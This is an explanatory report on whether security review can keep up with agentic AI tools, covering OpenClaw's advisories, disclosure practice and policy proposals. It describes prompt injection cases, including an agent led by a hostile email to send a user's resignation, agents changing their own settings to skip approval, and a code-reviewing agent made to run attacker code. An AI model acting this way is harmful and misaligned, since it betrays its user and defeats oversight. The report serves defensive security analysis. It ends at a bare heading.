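# Can security analysis keep up with new agentic AI tools?

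## Agentic tools and how their flaws are found and reported

An agentic AI tool is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, browsing the web or sending messages. To act for its user, rather than only produce text as a chatbot does, it needs access to things like the user's mail, files and accounts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 such products. It includes only those that can work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on their own, change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded tasks. Security researchers look for flaws in these tools much as they do in other software, although the language model behaves differently from conventional software.

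### The parts of an agentic tool

For example, an assistant might have access to its owner's email and be able to run commands on their computer. The owner asks it to go through the morning's mail and save the invoices.

The language model usually runs on another company's servers. It only takes in and returns text, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, has to open the mailbox. The harness sends the model the owner's request and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of text that specifies an action, here fetching the new messages. The harness fetches them, adds them to the earlier text and sends it all back, and the model returns another call, perhaps to save an attachment. This loop runs until the model returns a final answer. The model's context is everything it takes in along the way, including the request, the emails and the results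 of earlier calls.

Permissions are the harness's rules about which calls may go ahead. Our assistant might read mail freely but ask its owner before running a command. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source assistant of roughly this type, handles a command. OpenClaw checks it against a list of allowed commands, looks up the owner's approvals, and then executes it. Some commands run inside a container, a walled-off environment on the same machine, while others run directly on the machine with full access to its files.

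Memory is the stored history and notes that the harness puts back into the context later, so hostile text that gets into memory can still affect the assistant days afterward. Add-ons are third-party extensions, such as skills and MCP servers. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads and follows. A skill for invoices, for example, might explain how to name and sort them. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. OpenClaw loads its skills when a session starts and trusts them as much as instructions from the person who runs it, even when a third party wrote them.

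### Harness bugs and prompt injection

If the assistant also takes orders by chat message and the harness identifies its owner by display name, anyone can give it orders by changing their display name to the owner's. This is an ordinary software bug. Suwansathit and colleagues found the same basic mistake, trusting an identity field that the sender can change, recurring across OpenClaw's connectors to 15 messaging platforms. A programmer can fix it by checking an account number that never changes, and the patch fixes every copy that receives it.

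Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user's inbox contained a hostile email. The user asked the company's browser agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email while doing this, followed the instructions in it, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. No code had malfunctioned, and the agent had used only the access its user gave it.

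Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers learned to prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the text to the database in a form that it can never run. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the preceding text, and nothing inside it separates the owner's request from a stranger's email. Training and labelling can make a model more likely to ignore instructions in the email, but they do not create a boundary. David C therefore recommends limiting what a successful attack can achieve. One rule is that while a model processes somebody's text, it should have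 no more privileges than that person would get. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have no access to commands, making it much safer but somewhat less useful.

Opinions differ somewhat on how permanent the problem is. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved and compares it to scams aimed at people. The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), calling prevention impossible in the general case, though he noted that blocking in specific cases is getting much better. A commenter under the post objected that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. That objection to "impossible" seems fair, but it does little to help people using current models.

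The attack's success rate depends heavily on the test. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found that injections arriving by email succeeded in 2 to 20% of cases, depending on the model. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, found an average success rate of 19.6% across its models. The best commercial models do far better against fixed collections of known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports a 1.0% chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, compared with 9.2% for the strongest model from another developer.

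In a much harsher test reported in the same document, Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. The program then had 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1 and succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. An extra filter that inspects incoming content before the model acts on it reduced that number to 18. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the exact set-up they face and repeated failures may give them away. However, an attacker who can email a million inboxes can make many attempts.

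Safeguards outside the model can block attacks that the model alone does not. In browser tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios when the model ran alone, and in none with one filter on incoming content and another on outgoing actions. The harness can also make attacks easier. *LivePI* reports that in a group chat, the harness gave other members' messages the same label as the user's own, while tool results had a separate label. A patch can change that labelling but cannot remove the underlying weakness.

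Most published records describe ordinary bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 OpenClaw advisories by the part of the system affected, and only 11 concerned the model's context. This count is weak evidence of how dangerous prompt injection is relative to ordinary bugs, because advisories work best for flaws that a software update can fix, and prompt injection usually has no such fix.

### What examination in depth involves

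An automated scan runs a program over a tool and returns a list of suspected flaws. Static analysers search source code for dangerous patterns, and fuzzers feed a program huge amounts of malformed input until something breaks. Both are fast but raise many false alarms, so human experts have traditionally sorted the alerts, proved which flaws were real and fixed them, as *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, explains (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

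An in-depth review starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can reach and what they would gain. For the email assistant, anyone who knows its address is a possible attacker, because they can send text that the model will read. The reviewer then reads the code along the path from an incoming message to a running command, and notes each place where the program accepts something without checking it.

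This kind of reading can uncover a bad assumption behind many separate bugs. OpenClaw's list of allowed commands relied on the assumption that a command's text reveals what the command will do. But the same command can be written in many ways, and researchers kept finding new variants that got past the check. A reviewer who spots the assumption can ask for a different design instead of a patch for each variant a scanner catches.

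Next, the reviewer tests the tool live by installing it with dummy accounts, sending it hostile messages and watching what it does. Nothing really substitutes for this when checking for prompt injection, because the same email may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Testers therefore have to repeat each attempt.

The reviewer also tries to chain flaws together. Suwansathit and colleagues showed that the flaws in three OpenClaw advisories, each rated moderate or high, could be combined to let an outsider without a login run commands on the user's machine. Someone reading the advisories one at a time could easily have missed this.

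Security fixes need retesting because they can be incomplete. According to Lbath and colleagues, Li and Paxson found in 2017 that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had failed to remove the flaw completely. When an attack chains several steps together, the tester has to try the whole chain again, since patching one step may leave another way through.

AI has made scanning harder to distinguish from expert work. Agents built on language models can now find flaws in real software, prove them with a working demonstration and write a patch, all without human help. By August 2025, the best agents' findings and proofs held up as often as experts' did. As Lbath and colleagues acknowledge, this measure covers only the results an agent delivers, and nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed. A report of no flaws is therefore hard to interpret, whether it comes from an agent or a human.

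### The life of a flaw

The display-name bug begins when a programmer writes the faulty check, and it becomes dangerous when the maker releases that version. It may then go unnoticed for years. In 2026, researchers were reporting severe bugs at least a decade old several times as often as in 2025.

When an agentic tool has a flaw, its maker, an outside researcher or an attacker eventually finds it. If attackers find it first, they have a zero-day, a flaw they can use before the maker has a fix. Bilge and Dumitraş calculated in 2012 that zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public.

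An outside researcher who finds a flaw normally follows coordinated disclosure, reporting it privately to the maker and publishing it after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. The secrecy protects users while the maker works on a fix, and the deadline stops the maker from delaying indefinitely. Some programmes allow longer, such as the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days. The maker first triages the report, which means reproducing the problem and deciding how serious it is. Many makers also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for valid reports.

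Even finding where to report a flaw in an AI product can be difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found forms with between 7 and 53 fields. Google's bounty programme recognised four categories of prompt attack but accepted reports on only three. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Recipients do not share reports by default, so a person who finds a weakness common to several companies' models has to report it to each of them.

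Once a fix is ready, the maker publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The flaw usually also gets a CVE record, an entry in the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, with a unique number so that people can be sure they mean the same bug. Most records carry a severity score. The common system, CVSS, uses a scale from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much damage would follow. Scores of 7 and above count as high, and 9 and above as critical. A score rates one flaw at a time, so it will understate the danger of a modest bug that completes a chain. It also doesn't reflect whether anyone is using the flaw. Defenders check this in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack.

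The last step is installing the fix. The maker of a hosted tool runs it on its own servers, so one fix protects every user at once. Users of a self-hosted tool must update their own copies, and those who delay are worse off than before, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. In demonstrations, AI models have built working attacks from public fixes within hours.

Prompt injection only partly follows this process. Researchers can report a successful attack, but the developer has no faulty line of code to fix. OpenAI instead describes a continuous cycle. Whenever an automated attacker discovers a new class of injection, the company trains an updated model to resist it and releases that model to users of the hosted product.

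Coordinated disclosure also assumes that nobody else will find the bug during those 90 days, which is starting to look doubtful. A 2017 estimate put the chance of rediscovery at about 5.7% a year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and exploitation attempts began before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

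### How much skilled attention there is

Nobody has counted the people able to examine an agentic tool in depth. The closest available figure is a count by Lbath and colleagues of the people and teams credited in CVE records. It rose from 3,987 in the first ten months of 2025 to 10,326 in the same months of 2026. But the count covers finders of bugs in all software, from web browsers to routers, and 70% of the credits went to finders with no earlier credit. Fewer than half of the 2026 records name a finder. Finding one bug, possibly with an AI model doing most of the work, is also a much smaller task than examining a whole tool. The workload grew almost as fast over the same period, from 39,638 published records to 89,749.

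The set of tools to analyze is large and changes quickly. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 tools from 95 candidates, and they mention another public list with more than 600 entries. Of the 30, 24 had launched or received a major agentic update in 2024 or 2025, so a careful review of one version may be out of date a few months later. Only four of the 30 came with published safety evaluations specific to the agent. Add-ons give analysts more to review, because each one brings in instructions or code from another author, and an add-on that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with a tool that can send email.

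AI agents can take over much of the search for flaws, which is the main reason to think that attention to security could grow as fast as the number of tools. They help the people who receive the reports less. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues examined, outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. This problem began before language models. If it also holds for agentic tools, repair may be the scarcest skill.

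## Four views on where security effort should go

People who agree that expert attention is scarce disagree about where to direct it. Some want experts to examine agentic tools before the public gets them. Others would focus on tools already in use, on safer designs, or on AI systems that do the examining. Few advocates of one view reject the others, and some argue for two. They mostly disagree about what should come first when there is only one experienced reviewer to assign or one new law to write.

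### Examine tools before release

A flaw in an assistant with 100 users can hurt those 100 people and perhaps their contacts. If the assistant has 200,000 users a month later, the same flaw can hurt 2,000 times as many, though finding it takes the same work on either date. Politicians who favour early examination tend to start with this argument. In November 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill on the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI. One of them, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, said in the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies should have to prove they have "done their homework" before large numbers of people start using their systems.

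Concern about the speed of release extends beyond people who want new approval rules. Joshi (2025), in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, complained that companies were deploying agents faster than developers could answer critical questions about them. The Center for AI Policy's *The risks and rewards of AI agents cut across all industries* does propose an approval rule, under which inspectors would certify advanced agents before they leave the laboratory. It argues that regulating one industry at a time won't work because an agent can move from one industry into another. For example, a banking regulator might never look at a travel assistant that has started moving money.

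A maker also has the most reason to cooperate at launch. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes this argument from the history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. A company can't market a drug to doctors until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong motive to run trials and hand over the results. Once the drug is on sale, the agency can still monitor it and use recalls, but it has much less power to act and a weaker record of success. AI companies need no such approval, and regulators mostly pursue them after harm has come to light. The largest companies can budget for the fines.

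An approval gate puts the burden of proof on the developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how the FDA requires developers to demonstrate safety and efficacy at a series of gates, with more tests for riskier or more novel products. Without a gate, outsiders have to show that a tool is dangerous, often without seeing its code or the maker's own test results. A guest on Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* also credited approval with building up the FDA's own expertise, because it gave officials valuable information "before risk proliferates".

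The last premise is that design mistakes get harder to undo once people rely on them. Before launch, the maker of our email assistant could decide that the part that reads strangers' mail should never run commands. If the assistant launches without that rule, thousands of users might depend every morning on one part doing both a year later. The best support for this premise comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who prefers a different remedy. He observed in *The Summer of Johann* (2025) that the flaws vendors of AI coding tools had left unfixed seemed to be mostly ones where a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

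The proposals vary in strictness. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release but would leave the testing to independent organisations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and that this had failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking the Senate to have models examined more before deployment and to make independent audits mandatory. Britain has left open the possibility of requiring such tests by law, according to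 eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems and require them to pass tests before deployment.

All of these proposals concern models, but many flaws in agentic tools are in the harness. OpenClaw can run on Claude, GPT, Llama or a model on the user's own machine, and approving every one of them would not have fixed its display-name bug. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval works best for finished applications, because a reviewer can check those against a definite use. For a base model, nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. By that reasoning, requiring approval for agentic tools makes more sense than requiring it for models, yet the bills in Congress focus on models.

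Such a gate would also need a clear point of market entry. The FDA controls marketing, but OpenClaw is open-source code that anyone can download, and the AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* acknowledges that it isn't clear what counts as entering the AI market. The institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, and it acknowledges that its argument grew out of a meeting of experts on drugs and AI who did not always agree.

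Critics object mainly that requiring approval before sale would hold back the industry. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call it a recipe for technological stagnation, and AI Now grants that the FDA's hurdles hinder competition between drug companies. The usual reply is to scrutinize some products more than others. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell suggested trigger points for review, much as the FDA examines drugs more closely than food supplements. Under such a rule, a tool that only drafts text might launch at once, while a tool that reads mail and runs commands would have to wait for review.

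### Scrutinise tools after release

Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their products, particularly when people use them in settings that nobody considered during development. Someone will eventually connect an email assistant to a school's grade book or a set of door locks, for example, and the flaws that matter there may never have appeared in the test lab. Longpre and colleagues add that many of the most serious risks come to light through hands-on testing and failures in real use.

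In medicine, the Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) makes a parallel argument that some AI failures take time to appear because they depend on gradual changes in the data or on rare events. It would supplement testing before sale, which it calls necessary but insufficient. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* concedes a similar point about agents, warning that those that keep learning while people use them could disrupt today's evaluation methods.

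Outsiders also outnumber any test team, and Longpre and colleagues expect them to bring a wider range of subject knowledge, new ways of looking for flaws, independence from the maker, and more speed and volume. For example, an accountant might notice that an agent accepts a crudely forged invoice that a security engineer could easily miss.

The work of Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, shows some of what one outsider can do. In August 2025 Rehberger set out to publish more than 20 posts on flaws in agentic tools, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and GitHub, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). Every coding agent Rehberger reviewed had vulnerabilities, and the project took many weekends and evenings. The post calls for "a lot more testers". But these findings could also support the case for early examination,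 since the makers had the first chance to find the flaws and either missed them or shipped the tools anyway.

Hosted tools can also change overnight. If the maker replaces the model or rewrites part of the harness, a test from launch day describes an old version. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI makes the related argument that long-running collaborations with outside experts "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". In its work with the UK AI Security Institute on safeguards against biological misuse, testers and developers met about once a week for several months, and testing continued through two product launches.

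OpenAI's example from agent security is ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer and on websites where the user has logged in. A team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked it after its release. The team found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. After further analysis, the team got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

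This is an argument for long reviews, whether before or after launch. A maker could postpone its launch to give the same team the same amount of time, though OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer releasing first. Still, the maker would need to repeat the review for each major version, so the original launch date wouldn't matter much after a few versions.

Users remain at risk in the meantime, so the case for later scrutiny depends heavily on how vendors respond when someone finds a flaw. When Rehberger reported flaws, some vendors fixed them within days, others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying. Some seemed unsure how to deal with prompt injection but kept adding risky capabilities.

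Longpre and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reporting system. They propose a form that can send one standard report to several developers, coordinating bodies and public registries at once. The 49 experts who commented on the design included nine developers, among them staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form should save reporters a lot of time, although it can't make a vendor respond.

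### Design tools so that review matters less

By mid-August 2025, Rehberger had published attacks on about ten products, and Willison, who was summarising them, kept seeing the same few patterns. Each attack began by getting hostile text into the model's input, then typically sent out private data or ran commands on a machine.

Willison calls the three conditions for data theft the "lethal trifecta": a tool has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send information to the outside world. Because an attacker needs all three, a maker who removes any one of them blocks this kind of theft, including methods that researchers haven't discovered yet. Patching individual leaks is far less reliable because many ordinary functions can carry data out, such as loading an image from the web or looking up a website's address.

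OpenClaw provides the most detailed evidence that a few design decisions can cause many bugs. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted, 119 concerned the connectors to messaging platforms and 77 concerned the check on commands. If most of the first group came from trusting names that can be changed, and most of the second from judging commands by their text, then two mistakes account for roughly two-fifths of the total.

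The same researchers found trust decisions scattered throughout the system. Each of the 15 connectors had its own code for deciding who could give orders, and code in other layers made further trust decisions. OpenClaw never enforced the isolation of its containers, so the strength of that isolation depended on how the container software was configured. One malicious skill bypassed the command checks because its attack ran through the model's context.

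When an attack crosses several layers, a fix in one layer may leave the rest of the path open. The alternative is a single policy that every request has to pass, whichever route it took. Reviewers could then examine one piece of code closely, and a programmer who added a new connector would not have to write the check again.

The usual advice on prompt injection, including David C's, is to keep text from strangers away from powerful actions. The email assistant could do this with two models. One would read the mail but have no tools, and could pass on only a date and an amount of money. The other would save files and run commands but would never see the email. A hostile message might then put a wrong amount in the accounts, but it couldn't make the assistant run a program.

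Many makers rely on asking the user for approval instead. Several of the attacks on Willison's list got around this by having the agent change its own settings so it no longer had to ask. People are also unreliable at approving requests. In a policy brief in *Double Agents* (2026), the AI Now Institute warns that users under time pressure grow tired of prompts and stop checking them properly. The institute is much stricter than most in its conclusion, recommending against any agent that takes in untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. That would seem to rule out most of today's coding agents.

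Willison suggested in 2022 that some systems perhaps "should not be built at all until we have a robust solution". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is less restrictive. Its brief on agent security collects emerging practices for each layer of an agent, including the model, the harness and the tools, and allows deployment to continue while defenders try to keep up.

The lethal trifecta also describes a useful assistant. To file invoices, arrange meetings and send replies, a tool must be able to see private mail, read messages from strangers and write back to them. Makers compete on what their tools can do, so they have little reason to remove any of these abilities. That would explain why the flaws that stayed open in Willison's survey were the ones whose fixes would have reduced usefulness the most.

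Good design doesn't remove the need for review either. The barrier between the two models in the example is ordinary code, which can have bugs, so someone still has to check it. But they would have much less to read and would know where to look.

### Automate the analysis

No team of people can read every version of every tool, but AI systems perhaps can. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, October 2025) makes the case for relying on them. Its starting point is that AI agents were already finding flaws in bulk and criminals had begun to use AI for attacks. It argues that defenders can no longer assume they will have time to install a patch after a flaw becomes public. If attackers can find and exploit flaws at machine speed, defenders who search by hand will fall behind, however skilled they are.

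This argument works even if an AI system is no better than an expert. Adkins and colleagues name speed, scale, scope and sophistication as separate advantages, and think excelling at one is enough to make an agent useful. A mediocre AI reviewer that can check every update to a tool might catch more problems than a brilliant human who reviews it once a year.

Adkins and colleagues sketch how defence could develop from there. AI would first take over the laborious part of looking for flaws, much as better tools opened up reverse engineering, the slow manual craft of figuring out a program from its finished form, to many more people. Experts would then have time for problems that need creativity. Next, companies would make the search for flaws a routine operation, which the essay calls VulnOps, and eventually a step in software development. Many companies already build and test their software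 automatically whenever a programmer changes it. Adkins and colleagues imagine adding a search for flaws and an automatic repair at that point, before the new version is released.

This would be the most important step for agentic tools. If it worked, there would be little need to choose between reviewing early and reviewing late, because every weekly update would be examined before release. A marketplace could also examine each new skill as it arrived.

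In the essay's last stage, organisations find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor. Owners of self-hosted tools could then protect themselves even if the maker had lost interest. They would also face questions such as whether the patch is correct, whether the tool still works with the systems around it, and who is liable if it doesn't. Adkins and colleagues call all of this speculation, and they were writing about software in general. Part of it has since come true, as AI agents can now find and patch a flaw on their own.

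AI companies have begun to put parts of the idea into practice. One example is OpenAI's cycle of automated attacks and retraining, which outside researchers could not run because they cannot retrain the company's models. In June 2026 OpenAI also announced Patch the Planet, an initiative to support the maintainers of open-source software. Government testers use the same methods. For example, CAISI's team used ChatGPT Agent to help find flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself.

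However, the software under review can compromise an automated reviewer. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute demonstrated this in July 2026 with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The user only had to ask the agent to assess an outside library's code, a use that AI companies advertise. Hostile instructions in the library then led the agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

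Running the reviewer on a disposable machine with no passwords or private files would limit the damage. Its verdict might still be untrustworthy, because text that can make a reviewer run a program can presumably also make it report that everything is fine. A marketplace that automatically approved skills based on such reports would be an attractive target.

Automation may also shift the shortage of attention from finding flaws to fixing them. Outside maintainers already leave unfixed most of the flaws reported to them in bulk, and they will receive more reports as searching gets easier. Automatic repair could relieve them if they trust the repairs enough to install them without reading each one. Meanwhile, attackers can run the same analysis on the same release, and they need only one flaw that the maker's system missed.

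### Where the views part on the facts

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much convenience users should give up for safety and whether makers should have to prove a tool safe before selling it. Measurement can't settle those questions, but much of the disagreement depends on six questions of fact.

The choice between an approval gate and scrutiny after release depends partly on how early researchers examine a new tool. If they start in the first few days, while it has a few thousand users, their scrutiny could prevent much of the harm that a gate would. If they start after 200,000 people have installed it, the gate looks considerably better. It also depends on when attackers arrive, since a tool that attracts researchers quickly is likely to attract attackers quickly too.

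The value of holding a release for security testing depends on what the tests catch. A few weeks' delay would be easy to justify if testers usually found the flaws that attackers later use, but much harder if most of those flaws came from unusual settings or later updates. Finding a flaw also achieves little if the maker launches the tool anyway.

Add-ons need separate treatment because there are so many of them and strangers often write them. Supporters of early examination and supporters of automation both have reason to hope that screening can scale to every skill and MCP server that people upload. If screening misses carefully hidden instructions, or blocks so many harmless add-ons that staff start approving flagged add-ons without checking them, effort would be better spent on limiting what any add-on can do once a user installs it.

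Scrutiny after release improves security only if makers fix the flaws that testers report. Reports that nobody acts on may help attackers once they become public. If makers repair ordinary bugs but leave design flaws, more testers will mostly add to the list of known problems, and the case for settling the design before launch gets stronger.

Fixes also have to arrive in time. The maker of a hosted tool can fix it for everyone, and OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent is encouraging. With a self-hosted tool, thousands of separate owners each have to install the update. If most of them take weeks while attackers need only hours to learn from a patch, preventing flaws is worth far more than finding them later, and owners have a good reason to want automatic updates.

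Finally, it matters whether the flaws run out. If a tool contains a limited number of serious flaws and each repair leaves fewer behind, patient reviewers, human or automated, would eventually get ahead of attackers, who would find less and less to use. People who put design first instead expect updates to bring in new flaws and each bad assumption to produce new variants for as long as anyone keeps looking. A fall in the number of new reports wouldn't show which view is right, because researchers may have moved on to a newer tool.

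## How soon researchers reach a new tool

Researchers reported the first widely publicised flaw in OpenClaw nine weeks after its launch but only days after it became famous, and a fix was ready before most of its users arrived. Researchers reported hundreds of other flaws over the following months, too late to protect those users. The time researchers take to reach a new tool therefore depends on whether one measures from its launch or from its sudden popularity, and on how thorough an examination must be to count.

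### OpenClaw's first five months

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) dates the first release of the assistant, then called Clawdbot, to 24 November 2025. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had built it as a weekend project. It ran only on Macs and took instructions through WhatsApp. For two months it drew modest attention, and Steinberger maintained it alone.

On 26 January 2026 the security company Ethiack, which had noticed the excitement about OpenClaw on social media, installed a copy and set its automated tester, Hackian, to attack it. Hackian started at 1:21 p.m. and had confirmed a serious flaw by 3:05 p.m., as Branquinho recounts in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (2026). The flaw allowed remote code execution (RCE), which meant an attacker could run commands on a user's machine if the user visited a hostile web page. Ethiack reported the flaw that evening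 and proposed a fix the next day, and the maintainers had a fix in the main code by the night of 28 January.

The tool became Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw on 29 January. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) lists version 2026.1.29 as the first with the fix.

The hacker Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated a different attack on the tool while it was still called Moltbot, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. A second company, depthfirst, found Ethiack's flaw independently. Its write-up, *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), describes how an AI system flagged part of the problem in the code and a researcher combined it with another weakness. The write-up appeared on 1 February, the same day as NIST's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026),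 the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The Toronto notice dates the first public disclosure to 3 February, but Ethiack had published its account on 29 January, so relying on official notices for dates makes researchers seem slower than they were.

Many people began using OpenClaw just after the flaw was fixed. Within 48 hours of the second renaming, the tool was gaining 710 stars an hour on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, where a star is much like a bookmark. The University of Hong Kong's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach*, published on 3 February 2026, estimated from download counts that OpenClaw had 300,000 to 400,000 users. Both measures are rough, since people star tools they never install and may download the same tool several times. Anyone who installed the newest version on or after 29 January was safe from this flaw.

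Most other flaws became known later. Suwansathit and colleagues count 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April, in waves of 73, 150 and 247. The table shows the running total beside OpenClaw's star count. The mid-February star count comes from *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, a post by Fort, a co-founder of the security company AISLE. The later counts come from Li and colleagues.

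| Period in 2026 | GitHub stars | Advisories so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 200,000 | 73 |
| End of February to 3 March | 250,829 | 223 |
| Mid to late April | over 360,000 | 470 |

By mid-February OpenClaw had more than half of the stars it would have in late April, but only 16% of the advisories. If stars even roughly track the number of users, most early users were running software with many serious flaws that nobody had reported yet. Later changes to the code must have introduced some of the 470 flaws, though.

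The first wave brought about four advisories a day, the second more than twelve and the third about five. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the second wave arrived while the maintainers were still merging patches from the first. Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw blog that the usual routine of stopping everything for each report was annoying five times a year, but "fifteen times a day breaks the process".

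Between 10 January and 30 April the project received 1,309 reports, published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. These are the maintainers' own judgements, and some presumably depend on OpenClaw's rule that each agent serves one trusted person. A company whose employees share an assistant might consider some of the rejected reports real flaws. Even so, the maintainers, most of whom have day jobs, had to sort the valid reports from the invalid ones.

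Users also raised concerns, though not very often. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. They also checked 358 security-labeled issues on the project's GitHub page and kept 180. They did not verify that attackers could exploit what the posts and issues described.

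Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that took its name from OpenClaw's few days as Moltbot, had a similar start. By 2 February, six days after OpenClaw took the Moltbot name, Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, was already reporting on an investigation by the security company Wiz. Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that the site's database was "completely misconfigured" and that AI had written the whole app with "zero human touch". Nagli added that such an app can now go viral within hours. Nagli also called the exposure very simple and had seen it in many similar apps. Finding it so early took a quick look at an obvious weak point, not an in-depth review.

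### What the 470 advisories contain

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories among ten parts of OpenClaw. They also classified the techniques attackers could use and the stage of an attack at which each part is vulnerable. For selected flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix, which often shows what the programmer had wrongly assumed.

The gateway, the component that passes messages between the chat platforms, the model and the user's machine, had the most advisories, with 121. It also had the most severe flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. But in a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the check on commands had the most, with 46, and the gateway had 40. By April the gateway and the connectors to chat platforms had each passed 115, while the command check had 77. Three parts of the system with no advisories in February had a few by April. A reviewer who relied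 on the February list to decide where to look would have spent too much time on commands.

The paper's detailed analysis of the connectors covers 35 advisories, the February count, although its April table has 119. Of those 35, 13 came from trusting a display name, which the sender can change. Another 10 came from failing to verify that a message had come from the platform, and 12 from connectors that leaked secrets or passed hostile text to the model. Elsewhere the paper calls the display-name mistake the group's single recurring root cause, which seems too strong for a mistake behind just over a third of the flaws analyzed.

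The paper describes the first 73 advisories as a coordinated audit, but the work seems less organised in Fort's tally of the people credited. AISLE's AI system and the three people working with it were credited with 15, five individuals with between 4 and 9 each, and everyone else with a combined 31. AISLE sells this kind of analysis and ranked first in its own tally, but the credits are public and easy to check. Fort wrote that millions of people were running OpenClaw at that point and "very few have actually been auditing it".

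### How much one researcher can cover

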